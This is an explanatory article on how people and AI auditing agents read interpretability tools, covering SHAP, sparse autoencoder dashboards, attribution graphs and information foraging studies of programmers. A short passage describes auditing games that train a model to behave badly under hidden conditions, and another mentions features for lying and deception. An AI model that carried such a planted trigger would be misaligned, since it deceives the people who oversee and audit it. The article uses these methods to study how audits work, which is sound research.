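# How researchers navigate and misread interpretability tools

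## What does a researcher see when inspecting a model, and what counts as misreading it?

Interpretability is the study of what artificial intelligence models learn and why they behave as they do. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until the program does well on examples. Nobody writes the weights by hand, and a large language model has billions of them, so reading them one by one explains almost nothing. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difficulty to training, because people specify how a model learns but do not have the same control over what it learns.

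Researchers build model inspection tools, software that displays a model's inputs, internals or behaviour so that a person can work out why the model acts as it does. Some users built the model themselves. Others are auditors, who may be people or AI agents and who investigate a model for unwanted behaviour or its causes. Both groups see a selection of what the software computed, in a form its designers chose, and have to infer the explanation themselves.

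### The main kinds of display

The simplest displays belong to models that take a row of named inputs, such as age and education, and return one number. A generalized additive model (GAM) is plain enough to plot whole. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) gives the definition:

$$g(\mu) = c + \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j(x_j)$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected outcome, each $x_j$ is one of the $n$ inputs, each $f_j$ is a curve learned from data, $c$ is a constant, and $g$ is a fixed function that puts the expected outcome on a scale where contributions add up. Because each curve depends on a single input, the software can plot it, for example with age on the horizontal axis and age's contribution on the vertical axis. The user has to infer why the curve has its shape. A spike at one age may reflect something about people of that age or a fault in the data.

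SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, handles models too tangled to plot this way. It divides a single prediction among the inputs. In the definition that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the inputs one at a time, and records how far each one moves the expected prediction. The order matters, so SHAP averages over all orders:

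$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the full set of inputs and $f(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Suppose a model gives the average person a 0.24 chance of a high income and one particular woman 0.60. Revealing her age first raises the figure by 0.10 to 0.34, and revealing her education then raises it to 0.60. In the other order, education raises it to 0.54 and age adds the last 0.06. Averaging over the two orders gives age a share of 0.08 and education a share of 0.28, which add up to the gap of 0.36. A SHAP plot shows these shares as bars or coloured segments, or combines them over many predictions to rank the inputs. The shares describe the model's prediction, so the user must still judge whether more schooling would raise anyone's income. They also depend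 on how the software fills in the unknown inputs. One common method, as *shapr* (2025) explains, runs the model on implausible combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

Language models have no short row of named inputs. They take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of their layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers in that list tend to respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

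$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the fixed direction for feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on this token, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises activity, so nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to about 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

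These features don't come with names, so users try to name each one from a page called a feature dashboard. On the public website Neuronpedia, the dashboard shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the output tokens it promotes, how often it is active, and a box for trying new text. Many pages also show a machine-written label. In one labelling set-up listed in Neuronpedia's settings, a language model writes the label from the 24 tokens around each of the strongest activations and the ten most promoted tokens. The user has to infer what the examples have in common, and the evidence can be thin. On one Neuronpedia page for a Google Gemma model, the promoted tokens include "Resolved" and "tidy" next to word fragments in several languages.

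An attribution graph links features into a proposed chain of causes for one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a replacement for parts of the model, built from features, then compute how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output token. Nodes stand for features, input tokens, outputs and leftover error, and edges stand for contributions. When given the invented name "The National Digital Analytics Group" and the start of its acronym, their model completed the acronym with "DAG", and the graph had paths running from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features for their initials. The software prunes the graph, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and the behaviour explained by a fifth, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges may remain. In the open-source version, described in *circuit-tracer*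 (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), users click a node, look at the examples that activate it most strongly, write a label, and pin or group the nodes they think matter. The user therefore infers what every node means and decides which nodes belong in the explanation. Applying that explanation to the original model requires a further inference, because the replacement may use a different mechanism even though, with its error terms added, it reproduces the original's output on the prompt exactly.

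The logit lens takes less compute. A language model ends by converting its last layer's activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the lens applies that final conversion to an earlier layer. In the notation of *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), the result at layer $\ell$ is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell))$, where $h_\ell$ is the activation and $W_U$ the matrix that produces the scores. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in *interpreting GPT* (2020) with a grid that has one column per position in the text, one row per layer, and the top-scoring token in each cell. After the words "model with 175", GPT-2's intermediate layers ranked "million" first, but its last layers ranked a comma first. The true next word was "billion". According to Barez and colleagues, such a result shows only that the token can be recovered from the activation.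 The model may not use that token, so the column is not necessarily a train of thought. Two later methods change the conversion. The tuned lens learns a correction for each layer, and the Jacobian lens estimates how the activation influences later output.

Transcript and replay viewers compute the least. They show what a model received and did: messages, commands and their results, any reasoning the model wrote, or the successive positions of a game. The record may be complete, but it may also run to thousands of steps, so the user has to pick out the moments that matter. The user also infers what the model was trying to do from its behavior, much as one would with a person, though the resemblance may be misleading.

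### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose a housing association uses a language model to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine, and staff notice several reports of a gas smell in the routine pile. A researcher inspects the model with a tool like SAEfarer, which shows an overview of the model's errors, a ranked table of features and a detail page for each feature (*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

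An auditor collects 30 misfiled requests and opens a table of features, sorted by how much more often each is active on misfiled requests than on the rest. The feature in the third row is labeled "apologetic phrasing". On its dashboard, the examples that activate the feature most strongly all contain phrases like "so sorry to bother you again". The auditor hypothesizes that apologies make the model treat a request as routine.

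To test whether the apologies are to blame, the auditor deletes the apologetic openings from the 30 requests and runs them again. Nineteen now come out as urgent. This result is inconclusive, though many people would stop here. The apologetic openings are long, so deleting them also moves the gas smell closer to the start of the message, and the same result would appear if the model overlooks hazards mentioned late. A discriminating test would give different results under the two hypotheses. The auditor therefore replaces each apology with neutral text of equal length. If the apologies were to blame, the requests should now come out as urgent, but 29 of the 30 stay routine. When the auditor restores the apologies and moves the hazard to the first sentence, 28 become urgent.

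The auditor drops the first hypothesis and keeps the second for the moment, then settles the question by checking the log of raw inputs. The web form passes on only the first 60 words of each request, so the model never received the words "gas smell".

### Three errors

The auditor's first mistake was to look in the wrong place. The cause was in the web form, so the feature table could not reveal it, because a feature table covers only text that reached the model. This is a tool-induced blind spot, something a user misses because the tool does not show it or shows it where the user does not look. The label in the third row made that row look worth opening. Information foraging theory describes such choices as a trade-off between the expected value of information and the effort needed to get it.

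Misreading the display is a different failure, which the auditor avoided. The table was sorted by a column comparing how often features were active, but the auditor could easily have read it as a ranking of effects, with the third row as the third most powerful cause of misfiling. Similarly, someone who thinks a SHAP share is the change in the prediction when an input is deleted has misunderstood what the software computed.

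The auditor who formed the apology hypothesis read the display correctly but concluded too much from it. The feature did respond to apologies, and apologies did go with misfiling, but the display did not show that apologies caused the misfiling. Templeton and colleagues examine these kinds of claims separately. They ask whether the concept is reliably present when the feature is active, and then whether changing the feature's activity changes the model's behaviour accordingly. They also warn against reading too much into features for lying and deception, since a model can represent lies without telling any.

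In practice, the last two errors can be told apart by what would correct them. A user can correct a wrong reading by checking the tool's documentation, but correcting an excessive conclusion takes a new experiment. Some cases are harder to classify. A user who sees twenty examples full of apologies may conclude that the feature responds to every apology. They may have mistaken the strongest examples for a random sample, or they may have understood the examples correctly and generalised too far. Researchers can tell which only if they asked the user what the display contained. In everyday speech, all three errors count as misreading a model, and a study that reports only wrong final answers does not distinguish between them.

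### Ground truth

The housing case could be settled because the web form's limit was a checkable fact. Most inspections of a neural network can't be settled this way. No specification lists the model's features, so a wrong label contradicts nothing the researcher can see, and a plausible account is as satisfying as a true one. Checking can also be circular, because a label written from a feature's strongest examples will fit those examples. Hanna and colleagues say that how best to evaluate such interpretations is an open question. To measure misreading, experimenters therefore need ground truth, a right answer known independently of the reading, and they mostly have to create it themselves.

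One way to test for misreading is to plant faults in the data. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, took census records of people's incomes and, for a tenth of those earning over $50,000, replaced the true age with 38, the average. A model trained on these records predicts unusually high incomes at exactly 38, which appear as a spike in the plot. They then asked data scientists about the relation between age and income, and gave credit for any sign of confusion, suspicion or a wish to test further. In a later survey they added multiple-choice questions about the plots, such as which input ranked third in importance. The two measures detect different errors, because someone can read the ranking correctly and still not notice the odd predictions at age 38.

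Another way is to plant the behaviour in the model. Experimenters train a model to do something unwanted under certain conditions, then give it to auditors without disclosing this. This method comes closest to a real audit. However, the answer key lists only the planted behaviour, so an auditor who reports another real quirk may be marked wrong. A planted behaviour may also be easier or harder to find than one that arose accidentally.

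Held-out predictions can be tested without planting a ground truth. The user predicts what the model will do on new inputs, or after someone alters its internals, and the model's response serves as the ground truth. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) applies this to features by generating new texts similar to those that activate a feature and checking whether they activate it too. Eight of the features studied scored above 0.9 on an automated measure of interpretability, but none of the new texts activated them. For three of the eight, the way the generated texts began may explain the result.

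Experiments by Ameisen and colleagues show how a prediction can partly succeed. Their graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the rough size of the answer. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit was the one that 9 + 9 would give. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should give 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The results supported the separation between the last-digit path and the others, but not the idea that the model doubles the remaining digit, which the first test alone would have seemed to confirm. A successful prediction supports a reading only to the extent that rival readings would have led to a different prediction.

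### Whom the evidence is about

Ground truth can settle whether a reading was right, but how far the result generalizes depends on who did the reading. Few studies have observed interpretability researchers at work, and the nearest substitutes are studies of professionals who build or check more conventional models. For *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, most of them data scientists or machine-learning engineers. Such interviews show how people describe their work, but not how often they are mistaken. In *Gamut*, Hohman, Head and colleagues built an interactive tool for exploring models and used it to investigate why and how professional data scientists interpret them. This study is closer to practice, but it focuses on reasons and needs more than on accuracy.

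Kaur and colleagues measured accuracy with 11 data scientists in person and 197 in the survey. The 11 had spent two years in their current roles on average and rated their familiarity with the tools at about 4 on a scale of 1 to 7, so their expertise was more in machine learning than in the display they were reading. Specialists who use one tool daily might read it better, but they might also have stronger expectations about what they will find.

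Studies of programmers show, often minute by minute, how skilled people search for causes. But programmers have source code, which specifies what the program does even when they misunderstand it, and an auditor of a neural network has nothing equivalent. Students and crowd workers are easier to recruit in large numbers, so experimenters can randomly assign them to different displays and isolate the effect of each display. They usually lack the background to doubt a plot on technical grounds, so their error rates should not be used as estimates for researchers. Experiments on hypothesis testing, many of them with students, examine habits of reasoning general enough that expertise may not remove them, though that also needs to be tested.

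AI agents are the newest subjects of this research. An investigator agent audits another model by using tools and recording hypotheses. Experimenters can run it hundreds of times on the same planted behaviour and log everywhere it looked and everything it concluded. No study of people has recorded nearly as much detail. An agent's failure is direct evidence about audits that agents carry out, but only weak evidence that a person would fail in the same way, because agents don't get tired or see plots as people do.

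The evidence about interpretability researchers comes mostly from papers in which they describe their own methods. Ameisen and colleagues, for instance, label the features in their graphs by hand and say they generally found human labels more reliable than automated ones, but the people making that judgement had also written the labels.

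## How do people choose where to look next?

An auditor with a table of ten thousand features may have time to open only fifty. The auditor has to choose them before seeing what their pages contain, and that choice limits what the audit can find. Programmers looking for a bug in a large codebase have a similar problem. Information foraging theory began as an account of how people search document collections, and software researchers later adapted it to debugging.

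### The theory and its vocabulary

*Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) applies optimal foraging theory, which biologists use to explain how animals get the most energy for their effort, to people searching for information. The searcher is the predator and the information they need is the prey. Prey tends to lie in patches, such as a source file, a web page or a list of search results. Searchers can't see into a patch before they open it, so they use cues, such as the text of a link, to estimate whether it leads to the prey. This estimate is called the scent, and it may differ between two people who read the same words.

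The links between patches, called the topology, determine what a searcher can reach in one step and how long that step takes. A searcher's diet is the range of information they bother to read. Enrichment means changing the surroundings to make later searching easier, for example by bookmarking a page or running a text search that collects all the matches in one new patch.

Pirolli and Card developed the theory using a document browser called Scatter/Gather. The browser sorted a large collection into about ten clusters and showed each cluster's typical words and the titles of its three most representative documents. Users picked the promising clusters and had the browser divide them again. Each cluster was a patch, and the words and titles were its cues. The display resembles a feature dashboard, which also represents a large set of texts by showing a few of them.

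The formulas that follow describe the best a searcher could do given the time and effort that searching takes. Researchers can compare what people actually do with this standard. Pirolli and Card point out that using the formulas does not require assuming that people are perfectly rational or have unlimited time to think.

### What a search yields per minute

The central quantity is the rate of gain. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, takes the formula from Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*:

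$$R = \frac{G}{T_{\text{between}} + T_{\text{within}}}$$

$G$ is the total value of the information gained, $T_{\text{between}}$ is the time spent moving between patches, and $T_{\text{within}}$ is the time spent reading inside them. Value means usefulness for the task, which is often hard to measure. In the Scatter/Gather work, it was the number of relevant documents collected. In an audit, one page that rules out a hypothesis may be more useful than ten that are consistent with it.

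At any moment, according to Henley (2021), in *A theory of how developers seek information*, the searcher can go on reading the current patch, follow a link to another, or enrich the environment. The best option is the one with the highest ratio of value to cost. Searchers don't know either figure in advance, so they have to use their expectations:

$$\text{choice} = \arg\max_{k}\; \frac{E(v_k)}{E(c_k)}$$

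Suppose a searcher expects one link to yield 6 units of value in 3 minutes and another to yield 10 units in 10 minutes. The searcher follows the first link because its expected rate is 2 units a minute rather than 1, even though the second link has more total value.

The same reasoning determines the diet. If a searcher meets items of type $i$ at a rate $\lambda_i$ per minute of searching, and each yields $g_i$ and takes $t_i$ minutes to read, the overall rate is

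$$R = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i g_i}{1 + \sum_i \lambda_i t_i}$$

where the sums cover only the types in the diet. Bryant illustrates this with an example of Pirolli's. A woman runs a small business by email and earns \$10 on each order. One unsolicited message in a hundred saves her \$10, so a piece of spam is worth 10 cents on average, and any message takes a minute to read. When two orders arrive in an eight-hour day, a diet of orders alone brings in about 4 cents a minute, so spam at 10 cents a minute is worth reading. When an order arrives every hour, orders alone bring in about 16 cents a minute and she should ignore spam. The amount of spam makes no difference in either case. What matters is how much better she could do by spending the minute on something else.

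An auditor who skips every feature with a vague label is following this kind of diet rule. The rule makes sense only while clearly labelled, relevant features are plentiful.

### When to leave a page

The first examples on a page usually teach more than the twentieth, because later ones repeat what the reader has already learned. The ecologist Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem gives the best time to stop. A forager should leave a patch when its current rate of gain falls to the average rate for the whole search, travel included. If all patches are alike, each yields $g(t)$ after $t$ minutes, and reaching the next takes $\tau$ minutes, the best leaving time $t^*$ satisfies

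$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^* + \tau}$$

If a dashboard yields $g(t) = 10(1 - e^{-t/5})$ units after $t$ minutes, the yield per minute starts at 2 and falls steadily as the total approaches 10. Substituting this curve into the condition and writing $x$ for $t^*/5$ gives $e^x - x - 1 = \tau/5$, which has to be solved numerically.

| Time to reach the next dashboard | Best time on each dashboard | Value collected from each | Rate of gain per minute |
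|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 53 seconds | 1.6 of 10 | 1.67 |
| 2 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 5.4 of 10 | 0.92 |
| 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 7.8 of 10 | 0.44 |

Links that are quick to follow therefore favour shallow reading. When the next dashboard is one click away, the efficient reader leaves after collecting less than a fifth of the page's value. This is sensible if one unit of value is as good as another, as with relevant documents, but much less so if the reader needs to find the one example that contradicts the label.

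The order of the items also affects when people move on. Scatter/Gather listed relevant and irrelevant titles in random order within each cluster, so the rate at which users found relevant ones stayed roughly constant and they had no reason to leave early. Pirolli and Card calculated that if the browser put the most relevant titles first, users would gain information faster overall and spend less time in each cluster, because they would have a reason to stop before the end.

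People can follow the theorem approximately without doing calculus. Zalabak (2026) describes its leaving threshold as a running tally of past rewards, which requires no simulation of the future. The human evidence fits a slightly different procedure. In experiments by Payne, Duggan and Neth that Bryant summarises, participants switched between tasks as if they had a limited time for the current task and each success extended it a little. A searcher following this procedure stays longer after a few lucky finds, whether or not the patch has anything left.

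Information also differs from food in that reading a page doesn't use it up, and the reader can come back to it. Because these two differences could change the decision to move on, Bloomfield, Harbison and colleagues built an experiment around them in *Information Search with Depleting and Non-Depleting Resources*.

Scent also affects when people leave a site. Card and colleagues, in a study that Bryant also describes, analysed four web users in detail on two tasks. The users went almost straight to a theatre group's performance date and photograph, but they branched and backtracked when looking for a set of film posters, possibly because the links gave few clues to where the posters were. In both tasks, they tended to stay on a site as long as the cues suggested they would find something useful there.

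### Predicting a programmer's next move

We can't directly observe the value a programmer expects, so a predictive model has to estimate it from something visible. In 2008, Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues did this with a model called PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent), described in *Using Information Scent to Model the Dynamic Foraging Behavior of Programmers*. They assumed that the bug report describes the prey, so a link whose nearby words resemble the report should have a strong scent.

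Source code consists largely of methods, named blocks that each do a job, which programmers group into classes. A programming environment lets people jump from a method's name to its definition with one click. PFIS first maps the code's topology by recording every such link. It then collects the words at and around each link, splits compound names such as "getSafeXMLFeedURL" into ordinary words, and reduces the words to their stems.

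Next comes the comparison with the bug report. PFIS treats the words around a link as a small document and weights each word by a standard formula known as tf-idf. The later paper by the same group writes it as

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{\mathrm{freq}_{i,j}}{\max_v \mathrm{freq}_{v,j}} \times \log \frac{N}{n_i}$$

The fraction is how often word $i$ occurs in document $j$, relative to that document's commonest word. $N$ is the number of documents and $n_i$ the number that contain word $i$, so a word found everywhere gets a weight of zero and a rare word counts for a lot. The similarity between the link's document $d_j$ and the bug report $q$ is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights:

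$$\mathrm{sim}(d_j, q) = \frac{\sum_i w_{i,j}\, w_{i,q}}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_{i,j}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i w_{i,q}^2}}$$

The result is 0 if they share no weighted words and 1 if their weights are in the same proportions. PFIS rescales the scores of the links leaving each place so that they add up to 1, then uses each score as the probability that a programmer there will follow that link.

The last stage, spreading activation, sends imaginary programmers along the links:

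$$A(t) = \alpha\, P\, A(t-1) + E$$

$P$ is the table of link probabilities, $E$ marks where the programmer started, $A$ is the amount of activation at each place, and $\alpha$ scales how much activation moves on in each round. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1 and ran 100 rounds.

An invented example shows the effect in two rounds. A programmer starts in a method called showNews, which links to getTitle with a similarity of 0.30 and to getDate with 0.10. Rescaling turns these into probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which are the two methods' values after one round. Suppose getTitle links only to parseText, while getDate links equally to parseText and formatClock. After the second round, parseText has 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. PFIS now ranks parseText above getTitle because both paths lead to it, even though parseText may share no words with the bug report.

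The researchers tested PFIS on 12 professional programmers at IBM, who worked on two open issues in RSSOwl, a news reader with 193 class files. One was a bug that garbled special characters in headlines, and the other was a missing feature, the ability to delete old news items by age. The table gives the average correlation between each programmer's visits to classes and the visits each method predicted.

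| Basis of the prediction | Broken feature | Missing feature |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity alone | 0.204 | 0.171 |
| Links alone | 0.221 | 0.185 |
| PFIS, which combines the two | 0.278 | 0.167 |
| Visits of the other programmers | 0.328 | 0.212 |

All of these correlations are modest. Even the pooled choices of the other 11 people working on the same issue in the same code (last row) did not predict a programmer's visits very closely. On the broken feature, PFIS came fairly close to matching the pooled choices. On the missing feature, it had no advantage over its own components, and the differences among the three models were not statistically significant.

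The moves from one class to the next show the same contrast. PFIS marked 1,162 of the 37,056 possible moves as likely, about 3 percent. These included 42 of the 61 moves that programmers made more than once while working on the broken feature, but only 33 of the 103 they made more than once while working on the missing feature. That is still about a third, far more than a random 3 percent of possible moves would be expected to include.

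In *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues reused the recordings of 10 of the programmers for a harder test. Each method ranked the possible destinations, and the researchers checked how high it placed the one the programmer chose. On average, PFIS placed that destination 22.3 ranks higher than plain word similarity did for the broken feature, but 15.3 ranks lower for the missing feature.

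Plain similarity has an unusual advantage in this comparison because it uses the full text of the destination, which the programmer may not have read yet. It compares that text with the bug report, whereas PFIS uses only the words visible near the link. The search box also looks inside unread files, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the result on the missing feature, because programmers searched less on that issue (32 times, compared with 59).

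The researchers suspect that the two kinds of issue call for different models. A missing feature has no faulty line to find, so programmers looked for a suitable place to attach new code, and some created new classes that were not in the model's map. They also backtracked more, and PFIS had no way to represent backtracking. Of the moves they made more than three times on the missing feature, half (27 of 54) involved returning to a class they had just left or cycling between two classes, compared with 6 of 32 on the broken one.

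Two issues in one program, tackled by people new to its code, are limited evidence for a general theory, though later work broadened it somewhat. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) introduces a successor, PFIS2, that allows the searcher's goal to change along the way, and reports that it predicted programmers' daily navigation very well over seven months. In *To fix or to learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) found that goals affect how developers navigate. They asked some developers to fix a bug and others to learn enough to help someone else fix it, and the two groups chose different types of patches and succeeded with different tactics.

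The PFIS results show that visible words and links explain part of where programmers go, even though the programmers voiced hypotheses as they worked and the model includes none. The results don't show that the programmers went to the right places. The researchers chose issues that nobody could finish in the time allowed, because they were more interested in navigation than in the fixes.

### How often the estimates are wrong

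In *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally*, Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) examined how well scent guides people by comparing what developers expected from their navigation choices with what they got. Over 50 percent of the choices produced less value than the developer had predicted, and nearly 40 percent took more effort than predicted.

The first figure alone doesn't prove that developers are optimistic. If their predictions were too high as often as too low, about half of their choices would still disappoint them. Choosing the most promising link also makes disappointment more likely. Suppose ten links each have a true value of 5, and a searcher rates each one 3 or 7 at random. The ratings are right on average, but the searcher will almost always rate at least one link 7, follow it, and get less than expected. The cost figure suggests a smaller problem, since most choices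 took no more effort than developers had predicted.

The comparison also covers only the links that people followed. If a weak cue leads a developer to skip the file that contains the bug, the comparison doesn't count the mistake. For anyone worried about blind spots, these omissions may be more serious than disappointing links, and researchers would need to know where the bug was to find them.

Enrichment gives developers a partial remedy. *The whats and hows of programmers' foraging diets* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2013) found that nine professional developers spent half their time foraging and relied on enrichment more than the researchers had expected. Tools can also improve the rate of gain by making links quicker to follow, making patches richer, or improving cues so that people waste fewer trips. *An information foraging theory perspective on tools for debugging, refactoring,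 and reuse* (Fleming, Scaffidi and colleagues, 2013) examined whether the theory's equations could explain why some tools had succeeded.

### From source code to a list of features

The theory's terms apply quite naturally to a list of sparse autoencoder features. The mapping below is an inference from the definitions, since the studies above observed web users, document searchers and programmers.

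| Term | In debugging | In a feature list |
|---|---|---|
| Predator | The programmer | The auditor |
| Prey | The code that needs changing | Evidence of what causes the model's behaviour |
| Patch | A method, class or document | A feature's dashboard |
| Cue | Names and comments near a link | The automatic label and the figures in the feature's row |
| Scent | Expected relevance to the bug | Expected relevance to the behaviour under audit |
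| Topology | Calls, definitions and menus | Sort order, search results and links between features |
| Diet | The kinds of code and documents read | The kinds of features opened, such as clearly labelled ones |
| Enrichment | Bookmarks and text searches | Filters, pinned features and hand-written labels |

If the mapping holds, the automatic label strongly influences what an auditor sees. In the housing case, the label "apologetic phrasing" had enough scent to attract the auditor. A feature labelled "cut-off sentences" might have led sooner to the web form's 60-word limit, but a model like PFIS would give it almost no scent because it shares no words with a complaint about gas smells. People can make connections that word matching misses, but they have to do so before they open the page.

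Labels are also less dependable than the names in source code. A programmer who named a method usually knew what it was for, whereas a feature's label comes from mostly the same examples its dashboard shows. An auditor who follows a wrong label may therefore find a page that seems to confirm it. The auditor then records a success in a case where one of Piorkowski's developers would have recorded a disappointment.

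The leaving rule adds to the problem because opening another dashboard takes seconds and the strongest examples usually come first. If the first few match the label, the next few appear to add little, so the expected gain drops and the auditor moves on. The weaker examples further down are more likely to show the feature responding to something else. An auditor could therefore follow the theory exactly and still misunderstand what the feature does. The mistake would be treating agreement with the label as the gain to maximise.

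Large dictionaries can contain several features that look alike. Earlier models, including the original PFIS, did not account for similar variants of the same artefact, so *PFIS-V* (Srinivasa Ragavan, Pandya and colleagues, 2020) extended PFIS to people foraging among them. If five features have nearly identical labels, their scents will be nearly identical too, and the choice rule can separate them only by the effort of reaching each one. The auditor will probably open the one nearest the top. The column the tool sorts by, which may just be the default, would then determine which of the five gets examined.

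The topology of a feature table is less informative than that of source code. A link from one method to another usually means that the first uses the second, while neighbouring rows in a table may have nothing in common except similar scores. Attribution graphs are closer to code because their edges represent contributions. A version of PFIS could run on such a graph, using the complaint about the model in place of the bug report and the labels as cues.

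Researchers could also test the mapping without building a model. They could give auditors the same list of features, randomly swap the labels of some rows while leaving the dashboards and scores in place, and log which rows they open first. If the first clicks move with the labels, the labels supply the scent. If the clicks stay near the top whatever the labels are, sort order matters more, and better labels would do little to change where auditors look.

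## How do programmers form and drop hypotheses when they debug?

PFIS predicted part of where programmers went from words and links, without representing any hypotheses. Earlier theories of debugging gave hypotheses the leading role.

In Brooks's theory, which Lawrance and colleagues summarise from *Towards a Theory of the Comprehension of Computer Programs* (1983), a programmer starts with a general guess about how the whole program works. This guess is too vague to check against any particular line, so the programmer forms narrower guesses until one is specific enough to confirm by reading the code. At the lowest level, the programmer looks for beacons, which are familiar arrangements of code that usually indicate a particular operation. For example, code that swaps values inside two nested loops is probably sorting a list. Letovsky's *Cognitive Processes in Program Comprehension* (1986)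 added guesses that start from the code. A programmer meets a puzzling line, guesses what it does or why it is there, and then looks for an answer in whatever way seems easy.

Both researchers worked with short programs printed on paper. A reader could try to understand all of such a program before changing anything, which is impossible with a program of 80,000 lines.

Andreas Zeller recommends "scientific debugging", in which the developer keeps a log of hypotheses, predictions, experiments, observations and conclusions. If a search box fails to find "Paris", for example, the developer might guess that the search is case-sensitive, predict that "paris" will work, try it, note the result and then keep or reject the guess. *Explainable Automated Debugging via Large Language Model-driven Scientific Debugging* (2023) cites a survey by Siegmund and colleagues in which all the developers said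 they roughly followed this process, even without training in it. Observers, however, have seen less orderly debugging.

### Ten programmers thinking aloud

The recordings used for PFIS also captured what the programmers said. Lawrance and colleagues analysed the recordings of 10 of the 12 IBM professionals, leaving out a pilot session and an unreadable recording. Each programmer worked alone for up to an hour on each of the two open issues in RSSOwl, the 80,520-line news reader. They thought aloud as they worked, and the researchers messaged them to keep talking if they fell silent for long.

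At least two researchers classified the statements in each transcript. They counted a statement as a hypothesis only if it was explicitly about the code or behaviour that caused the bug, or about the fix. They also noted whether the programmer was starting, modifying, confirming or abandoning the hypothesis. Statements about what to look for, or about finding or losing a promising trail, counted as scent. One programmer, working on the garbled headlines, made both kinds of statement within moments. He found a method called getTitle and said "there we go!" (scent gained), decided that the title needed converting to HTML (hypothesis modified), and then wondered how to test whether a title was already HTML (new scent to seek).

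On average, the programmers made 4.14 times as many statements about scent as about hypotheses, and each of them talked more about scent on both issues. They started few hypotheses, sometimes only one or two per issue, and later abandoned about half of them. They confirmed some hypotheses while working on the broken feature but none while working on the missing one.

The programmers mostly modified hypotheses they already had. Modifications outnumbered new hypotheses by 5.57 to 1 on the broken feature, excluding one programmer who started no new ones, and by 7.16 to 1 on the missing feature. The researchers did not judge whether any statement was correct, so we can't tell from these ratios whether the modifications reflected good reasoning. A programmer could have been making progress by narrowing "something is wrong with the titles" to "this method doesn't convert them", or could have kept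 adjusting an idea to escape contrary evidence.

To see when hypotheses arose, the researchers studied two of the programmers more closely, watching their actions and facial expressions as well as listening to them. They divided the work into six activities: surveying the program, reading parts of it in detail, reproducing the failure, locating the fault, fixing it and checking the fix. Scent-seeking appeared throughout, but 76 of the 101 hypothesis statements came during fixing. This is partly because fixing took more time than everything else combined in three of the four sessions. Many of the statements were also about how to write the fix rather than what had caused the bug. For example, one programmer deleted code he thought his changes had made unnecessary, then realised he still needed it and put it back.

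The researchers also tried to follow each hypothesis from its first mention until the programmer confirmed or rejected it, but could not do so with their data. Programmers would set out to find one thing, notice something more interesting and follow that instead, so they could drop a hypothesis without testing it. This is efficient if the new cue is better, but the programmer may later misremember the old hypothesis as one they had ruled out.

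Lawrance and colleagues cite an older study by Eisenstadt that shows a similar preference. Eisenstadt collected 78 programmers' accounts of how they had tracked down bugs. In 27 cases, they had gathered data with only a rough idea of what they were looking for, and in 4 they had run controlled experiments.

### What happens when developers write their hypotheses down

Counting spoken hypotheses misses the ones people don't say aloud. In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) dealt with this by asking 20 developers to write theirs down. The developers came from a graduate software engineering course and had 0 to 20 years of industry experience, with a median of 2.

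Each developer debugged three web programs of 36 to 45 lines, all taken from Stack Overflow questions. In one, the code called a browser function that returns a collection of page elements but treated the result as a single element, so a hidden part of the page never appeared.

The developers received information in three stages so that they would report ideas before they could test and discard them. At each stage, they were asked for hypotheses and ways to test them. Two researchers judged whether each hypothesis named the actual cause concretely enough to verify. "A third-party library is to blame" was too vague, but "the program passes the wrong value to the library" could count as correct. Each developer completed one of the three tasks without further help, and those 20 sessions produced the following hypotheses.

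| Stage | What the developer could do | Hypotheses so far | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (7 minutes) | Read the bug report and use the program | 27 | 3 |
| 2 (10 minutes) | Read the code and documentation | 35 | 9 |
| 3 (20 minutes) | Edit and run the code | 38 | 15 |

The median developer reported one hypothesis by the end of the second stage and two by the end of the third. Some of the IBM programmers also voiced one or two per issue. Unspoken hypotheses are less likely to explain the low count in this study, because it encouraged developers to list as many as they could.

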